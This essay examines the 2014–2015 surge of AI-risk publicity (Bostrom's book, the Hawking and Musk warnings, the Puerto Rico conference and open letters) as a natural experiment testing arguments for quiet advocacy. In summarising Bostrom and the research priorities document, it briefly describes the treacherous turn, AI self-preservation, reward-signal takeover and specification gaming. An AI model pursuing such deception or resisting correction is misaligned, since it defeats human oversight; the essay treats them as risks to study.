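# The 2014–2015 Wave of AI Risk Publicity as a Test of the Case for Quiet Work

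## What happened between May 2014 and December 2015

AI risk is the danger that highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) escapes human control or causes a global catastrophe. Before 2014 very few people worked on it. Some of them thought the subject should stay out of newspapers and politics, and favoured quiet work, meaning research and private persuasion of the people who build AI. They feared that publicity might bring ridicule, turn AI researchers against them, provoke clumsy regulation or start a race to build the technology. Between May 2014 and December 2015 the subject became famous anyway, through a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, warnings from the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, and a conference in Puerto Rico that ended in an open letter. Nobody arranged this wave of attention as a test, but it can serve as a natural experiment because the fears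 can be checked against what followed. That requires knowing who did what, and in which order.

### The field before the wave

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest of the organisations involved, began operating out of Silicon Valley in 2005 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. That year Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford with money from James Martin, a futurist and technology millionaire. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) traced the founders of both institutes to one online discussion group of the 1990s. Its members were transhumanists, who hope to change the human condition radically through technology, and they discussed immortality and intelligent machines. A Financial Times reporter who visited FHI found about a dozen mathematicians, philosophers, computer scientists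 and engineers in a bland office block, thinking about meteor strikes and nuclear winter as well as AI.

Cambridge followed in 2012, when Astronomer Royal Martin Rees, philosopher Huw Price and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Nerlich (2023) recalled in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, a survey of the British press, that some tabloids called the new institute a centre for Terminator studies. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), near Boston, was the youngest of the four organisations. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*, physicist Max Tegmark, Tallinn and three others founded it in March 2014 and held its first public event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 24 May.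 FLI was about two months old when the wave began.

These institutes had few people, most of whom also had other work. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, estimated in MIRI's *An Astounding Year* that fewer than five people worked full-time in the summer of 2014 on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people actually want. He wrote this in July 2015, just before a fundraising drive, and didn't list names, so the figure is rough and comes from an interested party. Still, the field looks tiny unless his estimate was far too low.

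AI researchers had looked at the question once. In 2008–09 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft scientist who was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main professional society, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI, which met at Asilomar in California. Most members doubted that a machine might improve itself at a runaway pace, and the panel concluded that near-term problems deserved attention instead. Bart Selman, a Cornell professor who helped organise the meeting, described the mood to Khatchadourian as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen."

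From about 2010, before any of the publicity started, researchers made rapid gains with deep learning, a technique in which layered neural networks learn patterns from large amounts of data. In 2013 DeepMind, a British company whose founders wanted to build general AI, published results from a system that learned to play seven Atari games. Google bought the company weeks later, reportedly for half a billion dollars, and DeepMind's conditions for the sale included an ethics board to oversee its research. Anyone who credits or blames the publicity for later changes has to allow for this progress, which was another cause at work in the same months.

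From 2014, warnings about AI risk spread in three ways. Bostrom's book reached educated readers, famous people warned the general public, and AI researchers heard the argument at a closed meeting. The same names recur in all three, but the audiences received rather different messages.

### The book

*Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* takes its title from a term for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Its central argument rests on two theses from an earlier journal article, Bostrom (2012). The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very clever machine need not have decent values. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with quite different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources.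 Bostrom added that an AI able to improve its own design might pass human ability quickly, in an intelligence explosion, and that the first such system could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. His stock example is a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would have a reason to get rid of people, who might switch it off, and a use for the atoms in their bodies. He repeated the example in an interview, Bostrom (2014), in *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*. He also argued that good behaviour in tests before release would prove little, because a weak AI with bad goals may do best by cooperating until it is strong enough to stop. He called this the treacherous turn, in a passage available as Bostrom (2014), in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*.

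Bostrom did not predict when any of this would happen. The median expert in a survey he had helped run gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by mid-century, but Bostrom stressed that it could come much sooner or much later. He also did not ask for AI research to stop, and called the question of whether it should "somewhat idle" because so many people had strong incentives to continue. The book is mostly dry in tone, with bursts of alarm, and Bostrom told readers that many of its points were probably wrong.

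The book came out in Britain on 3 July 2014, according to a bookseller's listing that BillK (2014) quoted to a transhumanist mailing list in *Superintelligence*. Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, noted that it came out in the United States in September. It became a New York Times best-seller, which is unusual for a dense work of analytic philosophy from a university press.

In Fitch's *Letter from Utopia*, an interview from some years later, Bostrom said he had three aims for *Superintelligence*: to draw attention to the possibility that AI might succeed and turn out to be dangerous, to break the problem of control into pieces that academics could work on, and to give people a more realistic picture of humanity's future. He said he had no target audience in mind beyond an earlier version of himself, which in practice meant readers willing to follow a long argument. But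 because his first aim was to draw attention, the book shouldn't be treated as quiet scholarship that celebrities happened to pick up.

### The warnings

The first warning came on 1 May 2014, two months before the book, when The Independent published *Stephen Hawking*, an article by Hawking, Tegmark, the physicist Frank Wilczek and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook. The occasion was *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about a superhuman machine. They wrote that dismissing such machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake in history". They also wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks."

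The article was more measured than those lines suggest. The four began with the benefits of AI, then moved from the nearest danger, autonomous weapons, to economic disruption and finally loss of control. They complained that people were neglecting these dangers. If an alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades, they argued, nobody would simply promise to leave the lights on, yet that was roughly how people were treating AI. They named four non-profit institutes as exceptions, MIRI, FHI, CSER and FLI, the last of which Tegmark had just helped to found.

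Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, joined in on 3 August 2014 with a tweet that began "Worth reading Superintelligence by Bostrom" and ended "Potentially more dangerous than nukes." Pasick's *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (2014) reproduces this tweet and a second, in which Musk hoped that humans were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is a small program that starts a larger one and is then no longer needed. Twitter users shared or favourited the first tweet thousands of times, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk*. The book would not reach American bookshops for another month. Two days after the first tweet, CSER's staff wrote in *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014) that reporters were already pointing out how few research centres studied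 the problem.

Musk made his best-known remark on Friday 24 October 2014, when an audience member at a symposium of MIT's aeronautics and astronautics department asked him what he thought of AI. He guessed that it was probably "our biggest existential threat" and said, "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon." He also said, more importantly for policy, that he was increasingly inclined to favour "some regulatory oversight, maybe at the national and international level". Silicon Republic printed the exchange at length. Three days after the symposium, Kedmey (2014) quoted the demon remark in the headline, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, and also reported the call for regulation.

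Hawking's most famous sentence about AI had a similarly accidental origin. On 2 December 2014 an interviewer asked him about the new system he used to speak. Intel had developed it with help from SwiftKey, whose software learns a user's habits and suggests the next word, a basic form of AI. Hawking said such simple forms had been very useful, then added, "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." The resulting BBC story, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, also quoted Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who disagreed and expected people to "remain in charge of the technology for a decently long time".

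Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, followed in late January 2015, during a public question session on Reddit. "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence," he wrote, in a passage that MIRI quoted with satisfaction. He expected machines to take over many jobs first, which he thought could be positive if managed well, and to become dangerous a few decades later. He said he did not understand "why some people are not concerned." Gates also recommended Bostrom's book, and in a talk in China he again said he was puzzled by people who saw no problem.

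Apart from the newspaper article, these warnings were only a few sentences long and came from people who did not do AI research. A reader who knew the subject only from these short warnings would have learned that famous men were afraid, but little about why. The speakers did have ties to the small institutes, however. By January 2015, both Hawking and Musk were advisers to CSER.

### The closed meeting

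About 80 people attended FLI's first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The programme and group photograph in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) show that the guest list extended well beyond people who already worried about AI. All three founders of DeepMind (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman) sat on the scientific organising committee, with Russell, Horvitz, Selman and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. The presidents of AAAI and of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence attended, as did economists, lawyers and Google's general counsel. Musk also attended, as did Bostrom, Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky from the safety side. Tallinn paid for the event, according to CSER (2015), whose staff helped organise it.

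Superintelligence took up only part of the three days. Sessions on the first day covered AI's effect on the economy, and the last morning went to law and ethics, including who should be liable when a self-driving car kills someone. The second day opened with a panel on how and when researchers might create human-level AI. That afternoon there was a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", with talks by Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk. The organisers left two hours free after lunch on each of the two full days for small groups to meet on the beach. Tegmark told Khatchadourian that the participants were people not usually found in the same room, and that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks.

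The organisers admitted no journalists and adopted a stricter version of the Chatham House Rule. The rule normally lets participants use what they have heard but not reveal who said it. The organisers also required a speaker's permission before anyone shared that person's talk or statements. They did not announce the event until it was over, and a member of the LessWrong forum remarked in *Slides online from The Future of AI* that this secrecy was unusual. FLI's first public notice, *AI Conference* (Galef, 2015), appeared on 11 January, six days after the guests left. By then, most speakers had agreed to post their talks.

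The San Juan conference was quiet work by any ordinary definition. A small group with private money kept reporters away, invited the leaders of the AI field to a hotel and tried to persuade them. The conference is part of the publicity wave because of its date, Musk's presence and its public products. But a change among AI researchers after January 2015 could have come from the headlines, the private conversations in San Juan, or both, and the timing alone is not enough to tell which.

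The first product was the open letter, which CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reproduced in full on 11 January. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by then, including the DeepMind founders, Norvig, Horvitz and Tom Dietterich, AAAI's president. Hawking and Musk signed as well. In four paragraphs, the signatories described the field's recent successes, expected its influence on society to grow, and recommended more research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial". They wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." An accompanying document listed research priorities in computer science, economics, law and ethics. The words "superintelligence" and "extinction" do not appear in the letter, and the signatories did not request regulation or slower progress, so signing it did not commit anyone to Bostrom's argument. Thousands of others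 later added their names.

Musk then gave $10 million for a research grant programme that FLI would run, open to applicants anywhere in the world. Conn (2015) wrote in *2015*, FLI's review of the year, that Musk announced the gift at the end of the conference, but CSER published the news on 15 January. Most likely the participants heard first and the public ten days later.

### The rest of 2015

FLI began seeking publicity less than six months after it had kept reporters out of San Juan. In June its staff held a media outreach dinner in San Francisco, with Russell and Tallinn among the speakers. In October they relaunched the institute's website with the stated aim of drawing more public attention to AI and other existential risks. They also approached politicians. According to Conn, FLI took part in an event with CSER in September for an audience that included many British members of parliament,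 and Tegmark and Bostrom spoke at a United Nations meeting on AI safety the following month.

In late July, Russell and Toby Walsh, another AI professor, presented a second open letter at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires. Its signatories warned of a military AI arms race and asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. By the end of the year, the letter had more than 3,000 signatures from AI and robotics researchers and over 17,000 from other people.

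The two letters are easy to confuse because FLI published both, and Hawking, Musk, Hassabis, Horvitz and Norvig signed both. Even Nerlich's careful survey places the July weapons letter at the start of 2015, where the January letter belongs. The July signatories wanted a government ban, whereas the January signatories wanted research. The weapons letter was also about what armies might do with machines that obey them, so a researcher could support it while thinking Bostrom's worries absurd. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, signed it even though he had dismissed the fear of machine intelligence as a "Frankenstein complex".

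The last event of the wave was the founding of OpenAI on 11 December 2015. According to a newspaper report that Nerlich quoted, Musk, the investor Peter Thiel and others announced a $1 billion project to advance AI because they were worried about where the technology was heading. OpenAI was to be a non-profit laboratory, conducting open-source research and sharing its findings with everyone. Sam Altman, who led it with Musk, had been citing *Superintelligence* since at least that summer. Its research director, Ilya Sutskever, came from Google and, like Musk, had attended the San Juan conference.

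## The fears about publicity, and what would count as evidence for them

The founding of OpenAI looks like something that some advocates of quiet work had feared, but a fear counts as a prediction only if somebody wrote it down before the event. One argument against publicity dates from 2001, several others had been written down by the end of 2013, and some appeared only after the wave was over. The early texts also include replies to these arguments, so Musk and Hawking were not breaking an agreed policy of silence.

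### What people wrote before the wave

The oldest fear concerns regulation. Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000. They published his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, on how to design a benevolent machine, in June 2001, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky predicted that if anyone tried to get Congress to regulate AI, the resulting rules would be "completely unworkable". He also thought rules were unnecessary, because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were most likely to handle the problem.

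The computer scientist Bill Hibbard thought both claims were badly wrong. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) argued that corporations and governments would own the largest machines and give them their own aims, such as profit or military power, and that only "a strong public movement driving government regulation" could make them do otherwise. Yudkowsky (2003) replied the next day that he did not believe officials could look at an AI design and tell whether it was safe. He added that he couldn't write adequate rules himself, because no guidelines he knew of would protect a project unless its researchers already understood the problem well enough to have written them from scratch. In another message in the same exchange, he wrote that Congress "is not capable of understanding how little it knows".

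Yudkowsky (2008) later gave a more strategic reason for working quietly, in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He distinguished majoritarian strategies, which need most people to cooperate, from local ones, which a small group can carry out alone. He argued that political movements take decades and most achieve nothing, and that a hundred million dollars, though hard to raise, is far easier to get than global political change. He also thought the first machine to pass some threshold of intelligence might determine everything that followed. In that case, one careful team would have to succeed only once, and a mass movement would add little.

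The fear of a race has a separate origin. In a footnote to *The Singularity*, a philosophical paper on the intelligence explosion, Chalmers (2010) described a conversation with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy. Somebody asked whether the military or another branch of government might try to prevent the creation of advanced AI because of its dangers. The consensus was that they would not, since prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. Chalmers added that one might expect an arms race "once the potential consequences of an intelligence explosion are registered". Shulman (2011), a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, likewise thought that the prospect of overwhelming military advantage would work against any decision to hold back. The footnote contains the full reasoning behind the race fear, which is that officers who learn of the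 danger will conclude they should hurry. But Chalmers did not recommend silence, and he published the remark in a journal.

In December 2013, Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, turned that mechanism into a case for silence in an essay on international cooperation. A friend had warned him that if the idea of AI arms races became widely known, governments might take it seriously and start racing earlier, leaving less time for safety work. In the version published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), this warning led Tomasik to consider promoting cooperation between countries "without explaining why". He also reminded readers of the unilateralist's curse. When many people could each release an idea, one person who underestimates the danger is enough to release it, so harmful ideas come out more often than the group's average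 judgement would allow.

Tomasik's gut feeling was still that talking was not too risky, and he gave five reasons. Popular films had already spread the basic idea. Governments could not design inspections or restrictions without knowing what technology they were dealing with. If they thought about the problem decades ahead, they would see they had time to negotiate and would be less likely to panic. Analysts of military arms races seldom worried about discussing them in public, though he conceded that those who did might be keeping quiet. Finally, a concrete race scenario made a better case for global institutions than a general plea for harmony. He kept revising the essay until February 2016, and the later text cites *Superintelligence*, so some of these reasons may postdate the wave.

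The comments under Tomasik's original LessWrong post, *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, contain much the same disagreement. One member expressed the race fear: "One can't warn of the dangers of AI, without bragging of their power". Another thought that governments might overlook AI until it was too late, and that if so, "we should probably encourage it". A third asked whether Tomasik had just published an idea while it was still an open question whether to publish it. He answered that he had first consulted people in two private conversations, and that the consensus favoured posting. He also suggested that government attention might be an improvement, because two rival states can negotiate a treaty more easily than a dozen private developers can.

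James Miller, who had written a book on the subject, *Singularity Rising*, was less hopeful. He quoted a passage in which rival nations go "full throttle" even though they understand that haste could create a machine that destroys the world. Each would prefer a mutual slowdown, but neither can trust the other to keep to it. If Miller was right, informing governments about the danger would not be enough for cooperation, and Tomasik's replies would hold only if inspections also worked.

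MIRI turned away from public outreach in 2013, but it did not give fear of publicity as a reason. It had sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and announced that it would concentrate on mathematical research. MIRI (2013) explained that more outreach might have little value and that Oxford and Cambridge could do it with more prestige. Mathematics also attracted academics who had no interest in AI risk. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented on one draft result within hours.

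Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) records an October 2013 discussion in which outsiders questioned this strategy. Yudkowsky told them that civilisation was not handling the problem and that MIRI's mission was to "just go do it", with a community that did research and was not especially meant to influence anyone else. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the visitors, said that developers who build safety in from the start need less technical work from safety researchers, but "at the cost of much more outreach". Presumably he meant that somebody has to persuade those developers first. On that view, a purely technical programme only postpones persuading them.

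Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, had listed raising awareness as one of several options in his strategy series *AI Risk and Opportunity*, but by the end of 2013 that year's direct appeals had disappointed him. In MIRI's *2013 in Review* he estimated that its talks on controlling superintelligence had each drawn 15 to 50 people. Networking events had produced "negligible value". MIRI had also invited several major journalists to each of two events, which suggests that it was not afraid of the press, but no major stories resulted. For 2014, Muehlhauser planned to publish something about the film *Transcendence*, because it would "direct many eyeballs to our writings". He also planned to help promote Bostrom's book, and classed this as outreach to researchers because the book was a scholarly monograph.

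MIRI's own case for quiet work was therefore mostly that publicity wasn't worth the effort. The wave tests this claim too, because people far more famous than Muehlhauser brought a similar message to the public. If the wave influenced researchers or funders, his disappointing results reflect what a little-known institute could do with a few dozen listeners at a time, and are weak evidence about publicity in general.

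### Objections to mass persuasion

MIRI's supporters were more explicit about the fear that publicity could do harm. In *MIRI strategy*, a LessWrong thread from late 2013, a member urged the institute to write a plain pamphlet and spread it to a million people. Muehlhauser answered that MIRI had once tried a four-page pamphlet, which "accomplished nothing". Other members thought a successful campaign would be worse than a failed one. One argued that Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, had lost his credibility through overexposure, even where his ideas were sound.

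The most developed objection in the thread was that publicity might lead the people who could one day build the technology to dismiss its dangers. If environmental campaigners took up the cause, a clever student at MIT might first hear of the danger from someone he regarded as a luddite, decide that the argument was stupid, and feel confident that he could build a safe machine. The commenter compared this to genetic engineering, where bad arguments about poisonous food had led many self-described sceptics to see it as their duty to defend the whole technology, despite its real dangers. He also noted that in President Obama's first term the Environmental Protection Agency had managed to limit mercury pollution but not carbon dioxide, and that only carbon dioxide was a charged political issue. Another member worried most about "overreaction followed by a backlash of dismissal", and thought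 this would be far worse than obscurity.

Supporters of publicity replied that if the public began to worry, academics would have to address the issue, and that campaigning on climate change had helped bring investment into alternative energy. One of them added that bad arguments from outsiders might even motivate specialists to learn about the real risks, if only to correct the mistakes. A researcher trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-like abilities, thought both sides had missed that people like him had already heard MIRI's argument and found it unconvincing. He thought the institute should give them a proper technical case before it addressed anyone else.

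*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) had already provided a general vocabulary for such worries. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information. In one variety, the attention hazard, drawing attention to an idea increases the risk even though the idea is already public. This weakens Tomasik's point about films, because a general who has seen *The Terminator* may still ignore AI until a famous physicist warns about it in a newspaper. A signalling hazard affects subjects that attract crackpots. Serious academics avoid these subjects to protect their reputations, or study them with needless formalism that crackpots would find hard to imitate. In an evocation hazard, a vivid description sets off reactions that dry prose would not.

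Bostrom did not conclude that people should keep quiet. The paper catalogues harms, mostly with examples from outside AI, and he declined to weigh them against the benefits of openness. He also warned that clumsy suppression often backfires. The British government's attempt to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former intelligence officer, made it a best-seller. Three years after the paper, Bostrom published a book whose first aim was to draw attention to the danger of AI.

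Some arguments came too late to count as predictions. Holden Karnofsky, who visited MIRI in October 2013, did not publish his account of how publicity could backfire until 2016. A LessWrong member argued that *Terminator* jokes had been useful, because governments would race once they stopped finding the subject laughable. That post dates from 2017, since it discusses two *Doctor Who* episodes broadcast that spring. Both texts help explain how publicity might do harm, but their writers already knew about the open letter and OpenAI, so they get little credit for describing events that fit.

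### Six fears as predictions

Publicity might have gone wrong in six main ways, and each needs a definition narrow enough that events could contradict it.

The fear of ridicule is that journalists and the public will treat AI risk as science fiction, and that serious people will avoid the subject as a result. This is the signalling hazard applied to AI. British tabloids were already joking about Terminators in 2012, so more jokes in 2015 would not confirm much on their own. Evidence for the fear would also have to show that the mockery kept able people away.

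Researcher backlash means that AI researchers turn against safety concerns because of how other people publicised them. This is hard to test because researchers may also object to the concerns themselves. Ben Goertzel, an AGI developer and former research director at Yudkowsky's institute, rejected what he called its "Scary Idea" well before the wave, saying that nobody had laid out a clear argument for it. Evidence of a backlash would be researchers who were indifferent or friendly before 2014 and hostile afterwards, preferably citing the headlines as their reason.

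Dilution occurs when a field fills with people or projects that carry the safety label but do not work on the field's problems. Money and prestige would cause it by giving researchers a motive to rename their existing work. This fear is the least documented before 2014, when there was very little money to attract anyone. Muehlhauser came closest to expressing it when he complained that Yudkowsky's early appeals had brought in people who were interested in future technology but did not reason well about it. Dilution is also hard to measure, because someone has to decide which projects address the real problems, and the judges usually belong to the field.

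Premature regulation means rules that politicians adopt under public alarm, before anyone knows which rules would help. The fear of it involves two claims, that publicity brings rules quickly and that those rules are bad. Yudkowsky's 2001 prediction was only about the second. If no legislature acted after 2014, that would be evidence against the first claim but would not test his prediction.

Public alarm means widespread fear of AI that is stronger than the evidence supports and leads people to act, such as by boycotting companies or pressing politicians to intervene. One of the 2013 commenters expected frightened people to "go after companies like google". Alarm matters partly because it could lead to regulation, but it could also do harm on its own if it gave way to dismissal, as another commenter feared. Worried answers in an opinion poll are weak evidence of alarm, because people can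 tell a pollster they are worried without doing anything about it.

The race effect occurs when warnings about powerful AI lead more actors to build it, or to build it faster. The texts from before 2014 are mainly about governments, although Tomasik also wrote that private developers would speed up if they saw governments taking an interest. He cited a formal model in which competitors neglect safety to win. The effect could take many years to appear, so the lack of a visible race in 2016 would not rule it out.

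Stated as predictions, the six fears look like this:

| Fear | Earliest record | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridicule | 2011 | Coverage becomes more mocking and respected scholars stay away | Respected scholars and universities take up the subject under their own names |
| Researcher backlash | 2013 | Researchers who were neutral become hostile and blame the publicity | Senior researchers endorse safety work, and their students take it up |
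| Dilution | Only hints before 2014 | New money goes mostly to work that would have happened anyway | New entrants produce results that existing specialists use |
| Premature regulation | 2001 | Binding rules follow the headlines quickly, and specialists find them useless or harmful | Legislatures do nothing for years, or pass rules that specialists find helpful |
| Public alarm | 2013 | Many people protest, boycott or change their votes | People read the headlines and carry on as before |
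| Race effect | 2010 | New builders enter, or old ones speed up, and cite the warnings | Builders enter for commercial or technical reasons they had before the warnings |

If some of these fears came true, others would become less likely. A government that finds the idea of superintelligence laughable has no reason to build one before its rivals do, so ridicule gives some protection against a race. Credibility removes that protection. When the leaders of a field sign a letter about making AI safe, they provide evidence against researcher backlash, but they also tell ministers and investors that the technology may be powerful enough to worry about. Dilution also requires some success, because a ridiculed field has no money to attract opportunists. Even clumsy regulation might slow a race down.

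Some of the six fears predict opposite outcomes, which makes it easy to judge the publicity unfairly. Someone who held all six could point to ridicule if the field stayed small, to dilution if it grew, and to a race if the laboratories took notice. An admirer of the publicity could count the absence of ridicule as a success without asking who else had started to take AI seriously. A fair test treats each fear separately and accepts that good news about one may be bad news about another. Two opposed fears can also come true at once, among different people. Newspaper readers may laugh at a story about killer robots while an investor sees an opportunity in it.

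### Why the wave is a weak natural experiment

A natural experiment is an event that nobody arranged as a test but that researchers can use to estimate the effect of a cause. In London in the 1850s, for example, two companies supplied water to houses in the same streets, but only one still drew it from a part of the Thames full of sewage. The physician John Snow found far more deaths from cholera among that company's customers. The comparison works because the other company's customers show roughly what would have happened to similar people without the dirty water, which is called the counterfactual.

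There is no similar comparison group for AI risk, because AI researchers formed one international community, and news of the book, the warnings and the open letter reached all of it within about a year. The nearest substitute is to compare the same people before and after the publicity, which shows that something changed but not why. Explaining the change requires some guesswork about what 2015 would have been like if Bostrom's book had sold a few thousand copies to philosophers and Musk had not spoken publicly about AI risk.

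It is also hard to separate the effects of the book, the celebrity warnings and the San Juan conference, because all three came within nine months. Since the conference was itself quiet work, a friendlier mood among researchers in 2015 would not on its own favour either side.

The most important confounder is progress in deep learning, which was happening at the same time and could explain the same outcomes. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, four months before the first warning, so at least one large company was already spending heavily on general AI. In March 2016, three months after the wave ended, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Such rapid progress gave researchers their own reasons to think about safety and gave companies commercial reasons to hire more researchers. Deep learning could therefore explain a rise in safety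 research or investment after 2014 without any influence from Bostrom or Musk.

Progress in AI may also have helped cause the publicity. Hawking and his co-authors might not have written their article about *Transcendence* if machines had still been failing at simple tasks. In that case, even if publicity and investment rose at about the same time, progress in AI could have caused both.

Finally, most accounts of what changed come from people who took part, including staff at MIRI and FLI. They often know best what happened, but an honest organiser who has spent months on a conference will still tend to notice the people who changed their minds. Attendees who went home irritated had less reason to write about it. Signatures, grants, published papers and laws are safer evidence because outsiders can check them.

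### How far one piece of evidence should move a belief

The effect of a confounder can be put into numbers with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. All the figures here are illustrative. Suppose that in December 2014 someone gives the fear of researcher backlash a 50% chance of being right. In January, senior AI researchers sign the open letter in large numbers. That would be surprising if the publicity had turned them against the subject, so suppose wide signing has a 20% chance of happening if the fear is right and a 60% chance if it is wrong. The revised probability of the fear is the share of the total that comes from the cases in which it is right:

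(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.10 ÷ 0.40 = 25%

The signatures lower the probability that the fear is right from 50% to 25%, because wide signing is three times as likely if the fear is wrong. Only that ratio matters, so chances of 2% and 6% would have given the same answer.

There were other reasons to sign, however. The letter was mild, the organisers had spent three days with many of the signatories, and the progress of deep learning gave them reasons of their own to care. Suppose that these influences, if they were strong, would have produced wide signing with a chance of 70% whether or not the headlines had annoyed people, and that there is an even chance that they were strong. If they were weak, the original figures still apply. The chance of wide signing if the fear is right is now the average of 70% and 20%, or 45%. If the fear is wrong, it is the average of 70% and 60%,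 or 65%. The calculation becomes:

(0.5 × 0.45) ÷ (0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.65) = 0.225 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 41%

The same signatures now lower the probability that the fear is right only from 50% to 41%, because the confounder makes wide signing about 1.4 times as likely if the fear is wrong, down from three times. Someone who was certain that the other influences were strong would put the chance of wide signing at 70% whether or not the fear is right, and would learn nothing about the fear from the letter.

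Participants' reports are weak evidence for the same reason. If the organisers of a conference would probably call it a success whatever happened, their saying so is little evidence of whether there was a backlash. The dates of the predictions matter too, because someone who has already seen the result can make it look like confirmation by choosing how likely it was if the fears were right and if they were wrong.

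The most informative evidence is therefore something the confounders would not produce, such as a researcher writing that Musk's remark about summoning the demon had put him off AI safety. Progress in deep learning might well lead a researcher to sign a letter about the subject, but it gives him no reason to write that.

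## How AI researchers responded

The most obvious evidence against the fear of a backlash from researchers is the open letter of January 2015, which many of the field's leaders signed within months of Musk's and Hawking's warnings. The strength of that evidence depends on what the signatories thought they were supporting and what their colleagues were saying elsewhere.

### What the signatories endorsed

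The signatories described safety research as an extension of their field's existing work. They wrote that AI might help to eradicate disease and poverty, and they traced their concern to the AAAI panel of 2008–09. They noted that researchers had so far worked mostly on techniques that were "neutral with respect to purpose" and now had good reason to study how to make AI benefit society.

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a longer document by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), gave the details. Dewey was a researcher at FHI, and Hassabis, Horvitz and Dietterich were among the many who commented on the draft. The first half covers problems already visible in 2015, such as unemployment, privacy, autonomous weapons and possible lawsuits against makers of self-driving cars. It also divides technical safety work into four parts. Verification means proving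 that a system meets its formal specification, and validity means checking that the specification captures what people actually want. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner designed to clean up as much dirt as possible could satisfy its specification by repeatedly emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. Security means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system, and control means that people can still correct it once it is running.

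The second half applies the same four headings to machines that might one day surpass people at most cognitive tasks. It restates much of Bostrom's and MIRI's thinking in academic language. A system that rewrites its own program would need some assurance that the new version is reliable, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem is an obstacle to the obvious formal proof. A very capable system that learns from rewards might take over the reward signal and stop doing the task. The document also discusses Bostrom's point that a system with a goal has a reason to keep itself running, and uses MIRI's word "corrigible" for systems that would not resist correction.

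Russell and colleagues argued, without claiming that any of this was likely, that a non-negligible risk was enough to justify a modest research effort, just as homeowners buy fire insurance even though they don't expect a fire. They left superintelligence and the intelligence explosion to the end and introduced them mainly by quoting others, including the AAAI panel, whose members had reported "overall skepticism" but still wanted more research.

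The document contained a good deal of Bostrom's argument, but a person could sign the letter without accepting that argument or even reading that far. Some signatories plainly did not accept it. AI Magazine, AAAI's own journal, printed the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), with a little over a hundred of the earliest signatories listed in the order they signed. They include Goertzel, who had rejected MIRI's "Scary Idea"; Hibbard, who had quarrelled with Yudkowsky about regulation in 2003; and Etzioni. Etzioni's interest in safety long predated the publicity. In 1994 he and Daniel Weld had written that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe. All three men could want safe machines and still think Bostrom was wrong about superintelligence.

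Even so, the list includes the three researchers most closely associated with deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, as well as an IBM vice-president and several former presidents of AAAI. A younger researcher would have wanted to impress these people.

The first hundred or so names on the letter are better evidence of opinion within AI than the total count. The count rose from just over 70 at the launch to more than 1,000 by the time of CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, and had reached nearly 7,000 when AI Magazine went to press for its winter issue. Russell and colleagues put it at over 8,000, and the counter on the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) now stands at 11,251. But the later signatories described themselves as filmmakers, artists, students and health-care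 professionals, among other things, so most of the growth reflects how widely the letter circulated.

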